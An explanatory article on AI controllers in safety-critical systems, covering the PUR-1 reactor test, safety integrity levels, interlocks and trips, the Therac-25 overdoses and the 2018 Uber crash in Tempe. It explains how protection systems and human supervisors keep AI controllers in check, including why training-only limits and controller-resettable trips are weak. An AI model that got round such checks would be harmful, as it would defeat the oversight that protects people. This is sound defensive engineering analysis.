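# Human oversight and hard-coded safety interlocks around AI that makes real-time decisions in safety-critical systems

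## Control, protection and supervision in systems run by AI

A safety-critical system, such as a nuclear reactor, chemical plant, aircraft, car or insulin pump, is one whose failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage their surroundings. These systems also need control in real time, meaning that even a correct command is useless if it misses the deadline set by the physical process. Engineers have long left moment-to-moment control to automatic equipment while keeping two safeguards, a person who can intervene and a simple independent device that forces a stop. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now beginning to take over some of that control. How much the two safeguards help then depends a good deal on how engineers divide the work.

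A test that US researchers announced in July 2026 is a small, clear example of one such division. A reinforcement learning model, under remote control from Idaho, adjusted the power of PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in simulation, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn the highest total. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes two stages. The team, which also included the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, first closed the loop with a conventional automatic adjustment system, then added the learned model to make it more autonomous. The model only had to hold the power steady and damp small fluctuations. The test linked the laboratory's high-performance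 computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud facility in Virginia, and nobody on site moved a control rod by hand. The announcement is evidence that the arrangement works, but it gives little indication of how well, because it doesn't report the size of the fluctuations or the length of the run.

The model could move only an auxiliary control rod. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) very probably describes the same device in its account of the reactor's digital twin, a simulation updated with live measurements from the real plant. The rod in the paper consists of indium foils in a sealed plastic container on an aluminium arm, which a motor moves through the reactor pool. As the rod moves, it displaces some of the water that slows the neutrons, and this slightly raises or lowers the rate of the chain reaction. To measure these changes,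 the Purdue team moved the rod in short steps while an operator compensated with the reactor's own controls.

The AI had no access to those controls. PUR-1 has three control rods of its own, on a separate digital control system, and measurements leave that system through a data diode, a device that passes data in one direction only. The digital twin's commands go only to the test rig that holds the auxiliary rod. A badly wrong command could have moved that rod to the wrong place, but the reactor's safety systems would still have been available to shut the reactor down. Chris Ritter, who directs scientific computing and AI at Idaho National Laboratory, said "the reactor's own safety controls always have the final say in this experiment". This separation comes from how the team wired the experiment and is not a property of AI control in general.

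For real-time control of PUR-1, Theos and colleagues require the whole loop, from measurement through computation to a new command, to finish in under one second, because that is the reactor's operating cycle. Encrypting, sending and decrypting up to 2,000 signals took about 390 milliseconds in separate tests. The detailed physics simulations were too slow (one type took two hours on a computing cluster, another 8.6 hours), so the team trained fast approximations to replace them. If data packets go missing, an estimator uses a simple physical model to project the reactor's last known state forward until measurements return, and the controller can keep working from the estimate.

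The test has three roles that recur in every system of this kind. The *controller* continuously chooses actions to keep the system doing its job. It has traditionally been a fixed algorithm, but at PUR-1 it was partly learned. The *protection system* is separate equipment whose only task is to bring the system to a safe state when some measurement crosses a limit, regardless of the effect on steady power or fuel economy. The *operator* is the person who supervises both and can step in.

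Another Purdue design illustrates the difference between a cautious controller and a protection system. At a US review of microreactor research, Chatzidakis (2026), the reactor's associate director, presented a semi-autonomous architecture in which fixed rules first limit the actions the AI may consider. A neural network then forecasts how the reactor would respond to each remaining action, and a scoring routine picks the best. The software rejects any action that would exceed a safety constraint. This is sensible engineering and should make bad commands rarer, but the check appears to depend on the forecast, so it would miss a harmful action that the network wrongly predicted to be harmless. A protection system responds to what the reactor is actually doing. For the same reason, engineers also use interlocks, which are devices or fixed logic that block an action unless stated conditions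 hold, whatever the controller has predicted.

### From demand to accident

A *safe state* is a condition in which the hazard is absent and which the system can maintain without further skilled action. For a small research reactor, this roughly means that the control rods are inserted and the chain reaction has stopped. A large power reactor also needs cooling to be safe after shutdown, because its fuel keeps producing heat. An insulin pump that stops delivering cannot cause an overdose, but a patient who depends on it will fall ill if it stays off for long. An airliner at cruising height cannot reach a safe state immediately. How well engineers can protect a system depends heavily on whether it has a safe state and how quickly it can get there.

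A *trip* is the automatic action by which a protection system shuts down or isolates what it protects. A *demand* is an event in which the protection system must act to prevent harm. Demands can come from a stuck valve, a power cut, a slip by the operator or a bad command from the controller. When a protection system backs up an AI controller, the controller's mistake is a demand, and it leads to an accident only if the protection system also fails.

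This gives the basic arithmetic of the field:

accident rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

The last term is the probability that the safeguard fails when it is needed. For example, if the pressure in a chemical vessel climbs to a dangerous level once in ten years on average, the demand rate is 0.1 per year. If the pressure trip fails on one demand in 500, a probability of 0.002, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002 per year, or one accident in 5,000 years.

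Suppose the owner then installs a learned controller that runs the vessel more profitably but closer to its limits, so that a demand on the trip comes once a year. The accident rate becomes ten times higher, at one in 500 years, even though the trip is as reliable as before. A learned controller that kept the vessel further from its limits would lower the accident rate by reducing the demands on the trip.

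Engineers grade the second term in four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). The values below come from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety functions.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces risk | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
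| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The pressure trip in the example has a 0.002 probability of failing on demand, which puts it in SIL 2. To get back to one accident in 5,000 years with the more aggressive controller, the owner would need a trip that fails on no more than one demand in 5,000, a probability of 0.0002, which is SIL 3. In practice, engineers estimate the risk without the safety function, decide what risk is tolerable, and work out the required SIL from the difference. If even SIL 4 would not reduce the risk enough, they have to change the design or add another kind of safeguard, such as a mechanical relief valve.

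The right-hand column is for functions that operate continuously, for which counting separate demands makes no sense. Its upper limit for SIL 4 is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years of uninterrupted operation.

A SIL applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve or rod that acts, so the common phrase "SIL 2 software" is at best shorthand. The multiplication also assumes that whatever caused the demand has not disabled the safeguard too. If the controller and the trip read the same faulty pressure gauge, the false reading can lead the controller into an unsafe action and also keep the trip from responding, and the probability of failure on that particular demand is close to one. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is a main reason why technical standards have rules on separating protection from control and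 why the one-way link at PUR-1 is useful.

The PUR-1 demonstration provides neither number. Idaho National Laboratory did not mention a trip in its announcement, so the run exercised the controller but apparently left the protection system idle. Estimating how often a learned controller would create demands on the protection system at a power reactor would require a long operating record, not a single demonstration with a weak auxiliary rod.

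### Four positions for AI

"AI in a nuclear plant" can mean a search engine for manuals or a program that moves control rods, and the hazards of the two are almost entirely different. Sorting the uses by the role of the AI's output makes them easier to assess. An AI can advise a person, set targets for a conventional controller, command the equipment directly, or form part of the protection system.

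An AI adviser gives information or a recommendation to a person, who decides and acts. AI in the US nuclear fleet has this role in 2026. Nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had been offered AI tools during the year and most had accepted, according to extracts from an October *IEEE Spectrum* article in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The most widely available tool is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA. Its Californian developer, Atomic Canyon (2026), opened it in August, after a six-month pilot, to all North American plants that belong to three industry bodies. Staff type a question in plain language and get an answer with citations to the source records. A second function searches the industry's reports of past events by meaning instead of by keyword, and a troubleshooting guide is still in development. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon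 launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* traces the product line to a November 2024 installation at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, reportedly the first generative AI on site at a US nuclear power plant.

The other large supplier, Nuclearn, counts more than 65 US partners. Its main business is also paperwork, namely finding how a plant solved a problem before and preparing documents for the regulator. *IEEE Spectrum* wrote that the language models from both companies "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

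Equipment AI, a newer tool that Nuclearn (2026) announced in July, works a little closer to the machinery. It combines live sensor trends with work orders, operator logs and procedures to help engineers diagnose alarms. The company says the tool is in use at several plants and claims faster responses, but has not published figures. Although the tool only advises engineers, it can still contribute to a demand on the protection system. If it classes a genuine warning as a nuisance alarm and the engineer agrees, the fault stays in place.

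404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reported that, at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in December 2025, a US Department of Energy scientist set out a vision of AI and nuclear power supporting each other's growth. The article's headline presented AI replacing people in power plants as part of that vision. The products on sale in 2026 are far from able to replace them.

An AI in the second position sets targets, such as a power level or a temperature, and a conventional controller works out how to reach them. Engineers often call this supervisory control, a confusing term here because the supervisor is a program. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) proposes it for a reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt, using reinforcement learning that accounts for the condition of the plant's equipment as well as the plant's output. The reactor is a design concept,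 so this is research, not deployment. This arrangement is attractive because the conventional controller can reject or moderate an unreasonable target, if engineers have built it to do so.

A direct controller issues the commands itself, as the PUR-1 model did for one weak auxiliary rod. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025) studies a more ambitious version for microreactors, very small reactors that can be economic only if they run with few staff. Its learned controller turns the control drums, rotating cylinders that are the reactor's main means of regulating the chain reaction, so that the reactor's output follows a changing load. An error with the drums could matter far more than an error with PUR-1's rod, so the protection system behind the controller would have to do more. The work is a modelling study, and no such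 controller runs a commercial reactor today.

The remaining option is to put AI inside the protection system, where it would help decide when to trip. The nuclear industry has been reluctant to do this. An older Reuters Events article, *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, reported that the AI systems then under study would keep a human overseer and would not serve safety-related functions. Many cars with automatic emergency braking come closer. A trained image-recognition network helps judge whether a pedestrian or another vehicle is ahead, and the car brakes if the driver does not. The safety action therefore depends partly on a learned component, although this is not a protection system in the strict sense, because it usually shares sensors and brakes with the rest of the car.

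The AI's position in the system determines which term of the accident formula its errors affect. If it advises, sets targets or controls directly, its errors add to the demand rate, and an independent trip can still prevent an accident. If it is a learned detector that fails to see a pedestrian, the error adds to the probability of failure on demand, and the driver may be the only safeguard left.

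## What an interlock is, and the Therac-25 accidents

Strictly, an *interlock* makes an action impossible, or forces a stop, unless stated conditions hold. For example, the interlock on a microwave oven prevents it from running with the door open. An independent trip can catch a controller's mistakes, but people also use the word "interlock" for arrangements that depend on the controller.

The official definitions are similar. Electropedia's *interlocking device* (2001), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, describes a device that makes the operation of one piece of equipment depend on the condition, position or operation of another. A later entry, Electropedia's *interlocks* (2014), defines them by purpose as any equipment that prevents unsafe operation, which could include an effective fence.

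Everyday usage is even looser. The glossary of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists five senses, including two parts that fit rigidly together. In a standard for subsea equipment from the OPC Foundation, an interlock may do no more than warn the operator, and people with enough access rights can override it. So a claim that an AI system "has interlocks" means very little until the maker explains what physically happens to a forbidden command.

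### Permissives, inhibits and trips

A *permissive* prevents a machine from starting until some condition holds. In an example from Inst Tools, a training site for instrument technicians, a pump cannot start until its suction valve, which lets the liquid in, is open. A permissive usually stops acting once the machine is running. Automation Forum points out that if the valve then closes, the pump keeps running unless it has a separate shutdown.

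An *inhibit* blocks a particular action while a hazardous condition lasts. For example, an inhibit on a reactor might prevent a learned controller from withdrawing control rods while the power is above a set level, but still let it insert them. A trip forces a stop, whatever the controller commands.

Some engineers use "interlock" only for blocking commands and treat trips separately. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes this distinction. A US standard for mechanical presses, quoted in JurisPro's *Interlocks as Machine Safety Devices*, uses the word for both, requiring an interlock to prevent "initiation or continued activation" of the press. The broader usage suits AI better because a learned controller can do harm by starting something or by failing to stop it.

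The Petro Solutions' *Permissives and Inhibit Functions of Safety Instrumented Functions (SIF)* recommends defining all such functions as physical actions. For example, a rule that closes the fuel valves when gas pressure is low identifies the part that has to work, whereas a rule that permits a burner to start when the pressure is adequate could sit anywhere in the software.

Any of these functions can be mechanical, electrical or programmable. A mechanical interlock blocks movement with a bolt or a trapped key. An electrical interlock puts a switch or relay in the machine's power circuit, so opening a guard breaks the circuit. Both are *hardwired*, because changing their logic means changing physical parts. A programmable interlock is a program that reads sensors and cuts the power. It is *hard-coded* if the software does not learn and the AI cannot change it. Engineers need to check the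 second condition on the actual equipment because, HSE warns, even a remote diagnostic link can alter a safety function's software or settings.

### Loss of power and reset

Many interlocks need power to let the machine run and none to stop it. In a fuel shutoff valve, for example, compressed air holds the valve open against a spring, and the trip releases the air. A cut cable or a dead logic unit has the same effect, so these failures cause an unnecessary shutdown rather than an accident. HSE recommends this arrangement, which engineers call "de-energise to trip", but it cannot free a stuck valve. HSE describes actuators, the valves and motors that carry out the trip, as frequently the most unreliable part of the trip system. Some hazards also need an active response, such as emergency cooling or the injection of a chemical that stops a runaway reaction. The power supplies for these responses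 become part of the safety system and must be as reliable as that role requires.

A trip normally also *latches*, meaning it holds the machine in the safe state until someone resets it. In the pump example from Inst Tools, the running pump stops when the suction valve closes and stays stopped when the valve reopens. An operator has to reset the trip before the pump can restart. HSE accepts a self-resetting trip only if there is adequate justification. An interlock that only blocks a command releases by itself once the condition clears.

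Latching gives people time to find out why the machine crossed its limit, and it keeps the machine from restarting while somebody is inspecting it. It is also useful when the controller is an AI, because if the trip cleared itself, the controller could hit the limit, wait and carry on many times a day, placing another demand on the trip each time. If the controller could send the reset signal, the trip would be little more than a pause.

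### Alarms, self-checks and learned limits

There is a crude test for whether a safeguard is an interlock. Ignore how a forbidden command might come about, send it straight to the equipment and see whether the equipment carries it out. (Engineers would do this on a test rig.)

An alarm is not an interlock, because it only informs a person, and nothing blocks the action if that person is busy or unconvinced. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and never assumes a failure rate below one in a hundred, even when exceptional care has gone into alarm design and training. An alarm with a trained operator can still be a legitimate safety function. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* notes that the process-industry standard BS EN 61511 allows an operator who responds to an alarm to form part of the protection system.

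A check inside the controller's software can block commands the controller computes, but not commands sent directly to the equipment. The check also shares a processor and memory with the code it checks, so a single fault could make both fail (a common-cause failure). When HSE assesses risk, it treats a control-system failure as part of what starts the hazard and does not count the control system as protection.

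A limit that exists only in an AI's training or instructions is weaker still. Developers can penalise a reinforcement learning controller for causing high pressure until it very rarely does so, or instruct a language model not to open a certain valve. Both methods may well reduce the number of bad commands, and so the demand rate, but neither can stop the valve from opening if the AI still sends the command.

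### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. It contained no AI, but it is relevant here because its manufacturer dropped hardware interlocks when a computer seemed able to do their job. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits, regulators' files and correspondence.

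Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had earlier built the Therac-6 and the Therac-20 with a French company, CGR. Both were existing machines with a computer added for convenience. They could work without it and kept their hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. One programmer wrote the software over several years, building on code from the Therac-6. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded programming errors. It gave the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy as 10⁻¹¹, without justification.

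The main hazard came from a turntable that moved equipment into the beam. For shallow tumours, the machine used electrons, and magnets on the turntable spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, it used X-rays, which required a beam current about 100 times greater because a target and a filter absorbed much of the beam. A third position held a mirror for lining up the patient with the beam off. If the machine used the X-ray current with the turntable in either of the other positions, the beam would burn through the patient. Machines of this type traditionally had electromechanical interlocks to prevent this. On the Therac-25, software used signals from three small switches to check the turntable's position and control whether the beam could turn on.

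On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the other fields. By then the software had begun to set up an X-ray beam, a process that took about eight seconds and included setting several magnets. The programmer had intended the software to check for edits during that time, but once the first magnet was set, a subroutine cleared the flag that triggered the check, so the software missed any later change. A parallel task did read the correction and set the turntable for electrons, while the beam was still set for X-rays. The software appears to have had no check for this mismatch. Programmers call such a fault a *race condition*, because the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

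The screen showed "beam ready". When the operator turned the beam on, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. The reading was low because the intense beam had saturated the ion chambers, the sensors that measured the dose. The software classed the event as a "treatment pause", which an operator could clear by pressing P for "proceed", and she did. The patient had felt something like hot coffee on his back and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The operator could not hear or see him because the intercom was broken that day and the video monitor was unplugged.

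The Therac-25 stopped when it detected a fault, but the operator could restart it by pressing P, up to five times before it required a full reset. Pressing P was a reasonable habit given what operators knew. The manual did not explain the malfunction codes, and the operator's training had left her believing that an overdose was virtually impossible. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, an operator had pressed P four times on one patient while the display kept indicating that no dose had been delivered.

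After a second patient at Tyler received an overdose three weeks later, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the error, which required editing quickly. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained this. AECL's interim remedy was a hardwired interlock. It told clinics to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and fix the key's contacts open with electrical tape.

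A different fault caused the last accident, at Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987. The operator had turned the turntable to the mirror position to line up the patient. While the software waited for the set-up to finish, it ran a test routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass. It checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. The counter occupied one byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator pressed "set" when the counter was at zero, and the beam came on at full energy with only the mirror in its path. AECL corrected the fault by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding one.

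| Date and place | Estimated dose in rads (a normal single dose is about 200) | Outcome | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Patient lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip injury; patient died of her cancer in November | Unknown |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Well below the 1987 case | Surgery and skin grafts; minor disability | Unknown |
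| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Patient died from the overdose after five months | Data-entry race |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's reconstruction | Patient died from the overdose after three weeks | Data-entry race |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Patient, already terminally ill, died of related complications in April | Counter overflow |

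The doses are rough estimates, because clinics that simulated the faults measured very different values. The software could already stop the beam, but only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. The first Tyler patient received his dose in less than one second.

AECL's eventual solution included a hardware *single-pulse shutdown*. A separate circuit board monitored the signals from the ion chambers and blocked the beam after one pulse above a fixed threshold, independently of the software. Only administrative staff could reset it. Leveson and Turner describe it as protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors, presumably including errors that nobody had found. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable because it had concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation.

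The machine probably needed both the turntable interlock and the single-pulse circuit. At Tyler the turntable was in a legitimate position but the beam was wrong, so an interlock that checked only that the position was legitimate would have let the treatment proceed. At Yakima in 1987 the turntable was in the mirror position, with no ion chamber in the beam, so the single-pulse circuit might have had little to detect. Canadian regulators had asked AECL for an independent turntable interlock in November 1985, but AECL did not fit one at the time. Four of the six overdoses came after that request.

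### What happened on the Therac-20

The Therac-20 is close to a controlled comparison with the Therac-25 because it contained the data-entry fault that caused the Tyler deaths but kept its hardware interlocks. Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation therapy centre, had noticed that fuses and breakers on its Therac-20 tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students arrived, then gave no trouble for months. New students made many typing errors and corrected them in unusual ways. After hearing about Tyler, Borger found by experiment that certain editing sequences blew the fuses. According to Leveson and Turner, the machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance.

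In terms of the accident formula, the fault placed regular demands on both machines. The Therac-20 had an independent safeguard to meet them, while the Therac-25 relied on the faulty software itself for much of its protection. This comparison is strong evidence about the data-entry race but weaker evidence about Therac-20 hardware in general, because the two machines differed in other ways and nobody has shown that the older one had the counter fault.

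The Therac-20 also shows how an interlock can hide a defect. The fuses had been blowing since the Chicago centre acquired the machine, and apparently nobody treated this as a warning about the software. AECL had reused some Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, and its quality assurance manager did not know this. The Therac-25 lacked the hardware that had kept this code from injuring anyone. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which software runs, not of the software itself. Likewise, a clean record for an AI controller that works behind good interlocks does not show that the controller would be safe without them.

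### A wider cause than coding errors

Leveson and Turner warn against reducing the Therac-25 accidents to two bugs and a missing interlock. They argue that if software error was *the* cause, the only remedies are perfect software or no software. They also cite poor follow-up of incident reports, weak software engineering and unrealistic risk assessment. They consider the user interface a side issue, although some other accounts dwell on the P key.

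AECL's response to the Hamilton accident shows several of these failings. The company suspected a faulty switch and could not reproduce the failure, but still claimed that its modifications had made the machine at least five orders of magnitude safer. The physicist at Yakima later cited that figure to explain why staff had not suspected an overdose in December 1985. AECL had also told the hospital that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it knew about Hamilton.

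Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, wrote that three decades after the accidents, software still often replaced standard hardware interlocks in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants, and often controlled the interlocks that remained. She also argued that nearly all software-related accidents come from wrong specifications rather than coding errors. Interlocks can fail in the same way, because a hardwired trip set at the wrong limit can work as designed and still not protect anyone.

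She says that in every software-related accident she had investigated or read about, decision makers had relied on a probabilistic risk assessment that convinced them the accident could not occur. She thinks engineers should not assign failure probabilities to software flaws. She bases this on long experience rather than a count, and accident investigators rarely see the assessments that turned out to be right. Still, the 10⁻¹¹ in AECL's analysis is a good reason to ask where any such figure comes from.

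### Three hard examples

A *programmable safety controller* is a separate industrial computer that runs fixed trip logic. According to Margetts (1987), the traditional objections to using programmable controllers for this are that engineers can hardly test every combination of inputs and outputs, and cannot always guarantee that the outputs fail to a known safe state. These are good reasons for simple programs and careful design, but the device can still be an interlock if the AI cannot alter its logic and the controller can cut the power by itself. The Therac-25's software was also fixed, so being hard-coded is not enough. AECL's mistake was to give control and most of the protection to one program. Another division of the company wrote a program dedicated to safety, the shutdown software for a nuclear power plant, which had its own safety analysis in 1989.

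A frozen neural network that can trip a machine is harder to classify. Suppose a network watches a robot through a camera and cuts the power when it detects a person nearby. Its weights no longer change, the robot's controller cannot alter it, and its trip does stop a forbidden movement. But it has no stated trip condition like that of a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening that trips when something blocks a beam. The network trips when its output crosses a threshold, and nobody can list the scenes that will make it do so. The relay it drives is an interlock, but the detector is a learned component and needs evidence of its own. The detector may still be a useful addition if it can only cause extra stops and cannot suppress another trip. HSE calls learning systems "novel" when they control a process directly and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks, and a learned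 trip should be treated with at least as much suspicion.

An emergency stop works only if a person notices the danger and presses the button. The circuit behind the button is usually an interlock, since the machine cannot run while the button is in, and the button stays in until someone releases it. If the circuit fails once in 1,000 demands and the person fails once in ten, which is HSE's typical figure, the whole safeguard fails with probability 1 − (0.999 × 0.9), or about 0.101. Making the circuit ten times more reliable would barely change that. The Therac-25 installations had emergency switches too, but the first overdose at Tyler was over in less than a second, before anyone could have reached one.

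## What a human supervisor can do in the time available

Any safeguard that relies on a person can be too slow, as the emergency switches were at Tyler. The usual terms for human supervision tend to obscure this.

With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody can step in. Control-room researchers also use "out of the loop" to describe a state of mind. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) applies it to operators who have watched automation run a plant for long periods and are no longer engaged when an alarm sounds and they are suddenly needed.

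These labels describe what a person is allowed to do, which may be more than they can manage. If a controller can cause harm within half a second, a human "on the loop" cannot intervene in time, even if the safety documents say otherwise. Requiring approval before the AI acts avoids this problem, but most physical processes continue while the person decides. A reactor that is losing its cooling, for example, keeps heating up while the AI's proposed remedy awaits approval.

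Whether supervision can work at all depends on a sum:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the action to take effect < time until harm

The fifth term is easy to forget. A valve takes time to close and a car takes time to stop, which leaves the person less time to think. A late alarm also shortens that time, because the first term cannot begin until there is something to notice.

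### The sum for a plant, a power grid and a car

Amazu and colleagues ran their experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest of their three scenarios, the cooling water for a heat exchanger fails and the reactor starts to overheat. The control-room operator has to send a colleague out into the plant to repair the fault, and the researchers assumed that the repair would be finished by the 18th minute. Until then, the operator has to hold the temperature down by hand. If the repair took 12 minutes, for example, that would leave six minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and send someone. The operator also has a shorter deadline, because the first manual correction must take effect before the reactor overheats. The operator has more time here than in most emergencies, but HSE still typically assumes that operators fail on one alarm in ten.

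On a power grid, the time an operator has to act depends on the type of fault. When a transmission line short-circuits, relays open the circuit breakers in a fraction of a second, and the operator learns about it afterwards. An overloaded line leaves more time, because automatic equipment disconnects it only after the current has heated the metal and the line has expanded too far. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues), which grid, rail and air traffic operators helped to write, uses the term "Last Time To Decide" for the latest moment at which an action can still work, calculated as the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect.

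Suppose that an overloaded line will disconnect 20 minutes after the alarm, and that a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output enough to relieve it. The engineer must then decide within 8 minutes of the alarm. Grid engineers mostly search for remedies by hand and verify them in simulations, according to Mussi and colleagues. If the engineer needs two minutes to understand the overload and three to simulate each remedy, they can check two. Rerouting the current by switching equipment at a substation might take only one minute, which would extend the deadline to 19 minutes and leave time for five simulations. These durations are invented, but operators do use this method. An AI assistant that proposes good remedies could save time without controlling anything.

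There are plenty of measurements for cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured takeover time from an alert, or from the start of a critical event, to the driver's first intervention, which covers the first four terms of the sum. The mean of the 520 average times reported for different groups and conditions was 2.72 seconds. A car at 44 mph travels about 54 metres in that time. Braking hard on a dry road, at 0.92 g, it needs another 21 metres to stop, for a total of 75 metres. When drivers were holding a phone or another device, the average takeover time was 3.61 seconds, which raises the total to about 92 metres. If the hazard is closer than the total stopping distance, a driver with an average takeover time can reduce the impact by braking but can't stop in time.

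### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The speed and braking figures in that example come from a real crash. One night in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo XC90 with an experimental automated driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The Uber operator in the driver's seat was a human on the loop, because company rules required her to watch the road, hover her hands over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's own data and cameras.

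| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging) registers an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
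| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; a one-second hold on braking begins | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Hold ends; alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Impact at about 39 mph | |
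| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that history it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road, so it treated her either as stationary or as travelling along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even a correct classification might not have been enough at first, because the software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and would have had to infer that she was crossing from her continuous movement.

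Uber's engineers built in the one-second hold because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.71 g, the system suppressed braking for a second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when the hold began. If moderate braking could still prevent the collision after the hold, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

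The software took 4.4 of the available 5.6 seconds to recognise the emergency, and the hold took one more, which left the operator 0.2 seconds after the alert. The shortest average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues collected for any condition was 0.69 seconds. An alert that late added almost nothing to Uber's plan for emergencies, which relied on the operator noticing the hazard unaided.

The Volvo had its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun to brake at 1.4 seconds.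 The car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed ideal sensors, so the results probably overstate how well its system would have performed. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

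Meanwhile the operator was looking at her phone, and records from a video-streaming application showed that it streamed throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. The NTSB thought an attentive person could have prevented the crash. When the car came out of a curve, the pedestrian was about 74 metres away and visible under the streetlights, and the Board estimated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. The Board seems to have subtracted the whole stopping time of 2.1 seconds from the 3.9 seconds remaining, which is cautious, because a braking car covers less ground than one at constant speed in the same time. In the pooled studies, drivers who had to monitor the road themselves took over in 2.14 seconds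 on average. By the arithmetic above, a driver who took that long would have stopped about ten metres short of the pedestrian.

The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing failures by Uber's test group, including poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and no adequate measures against inattention. The cars had inward-facing cameras, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one, who now had to watch the road and make notes on a tablet. The Board further cited the woman's crossing, which drugs may have influenced, and weak state oversight of testing. (Whether it is fair to put a supervisor first on such a list is a separate argument.)

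### Why watching is so hard

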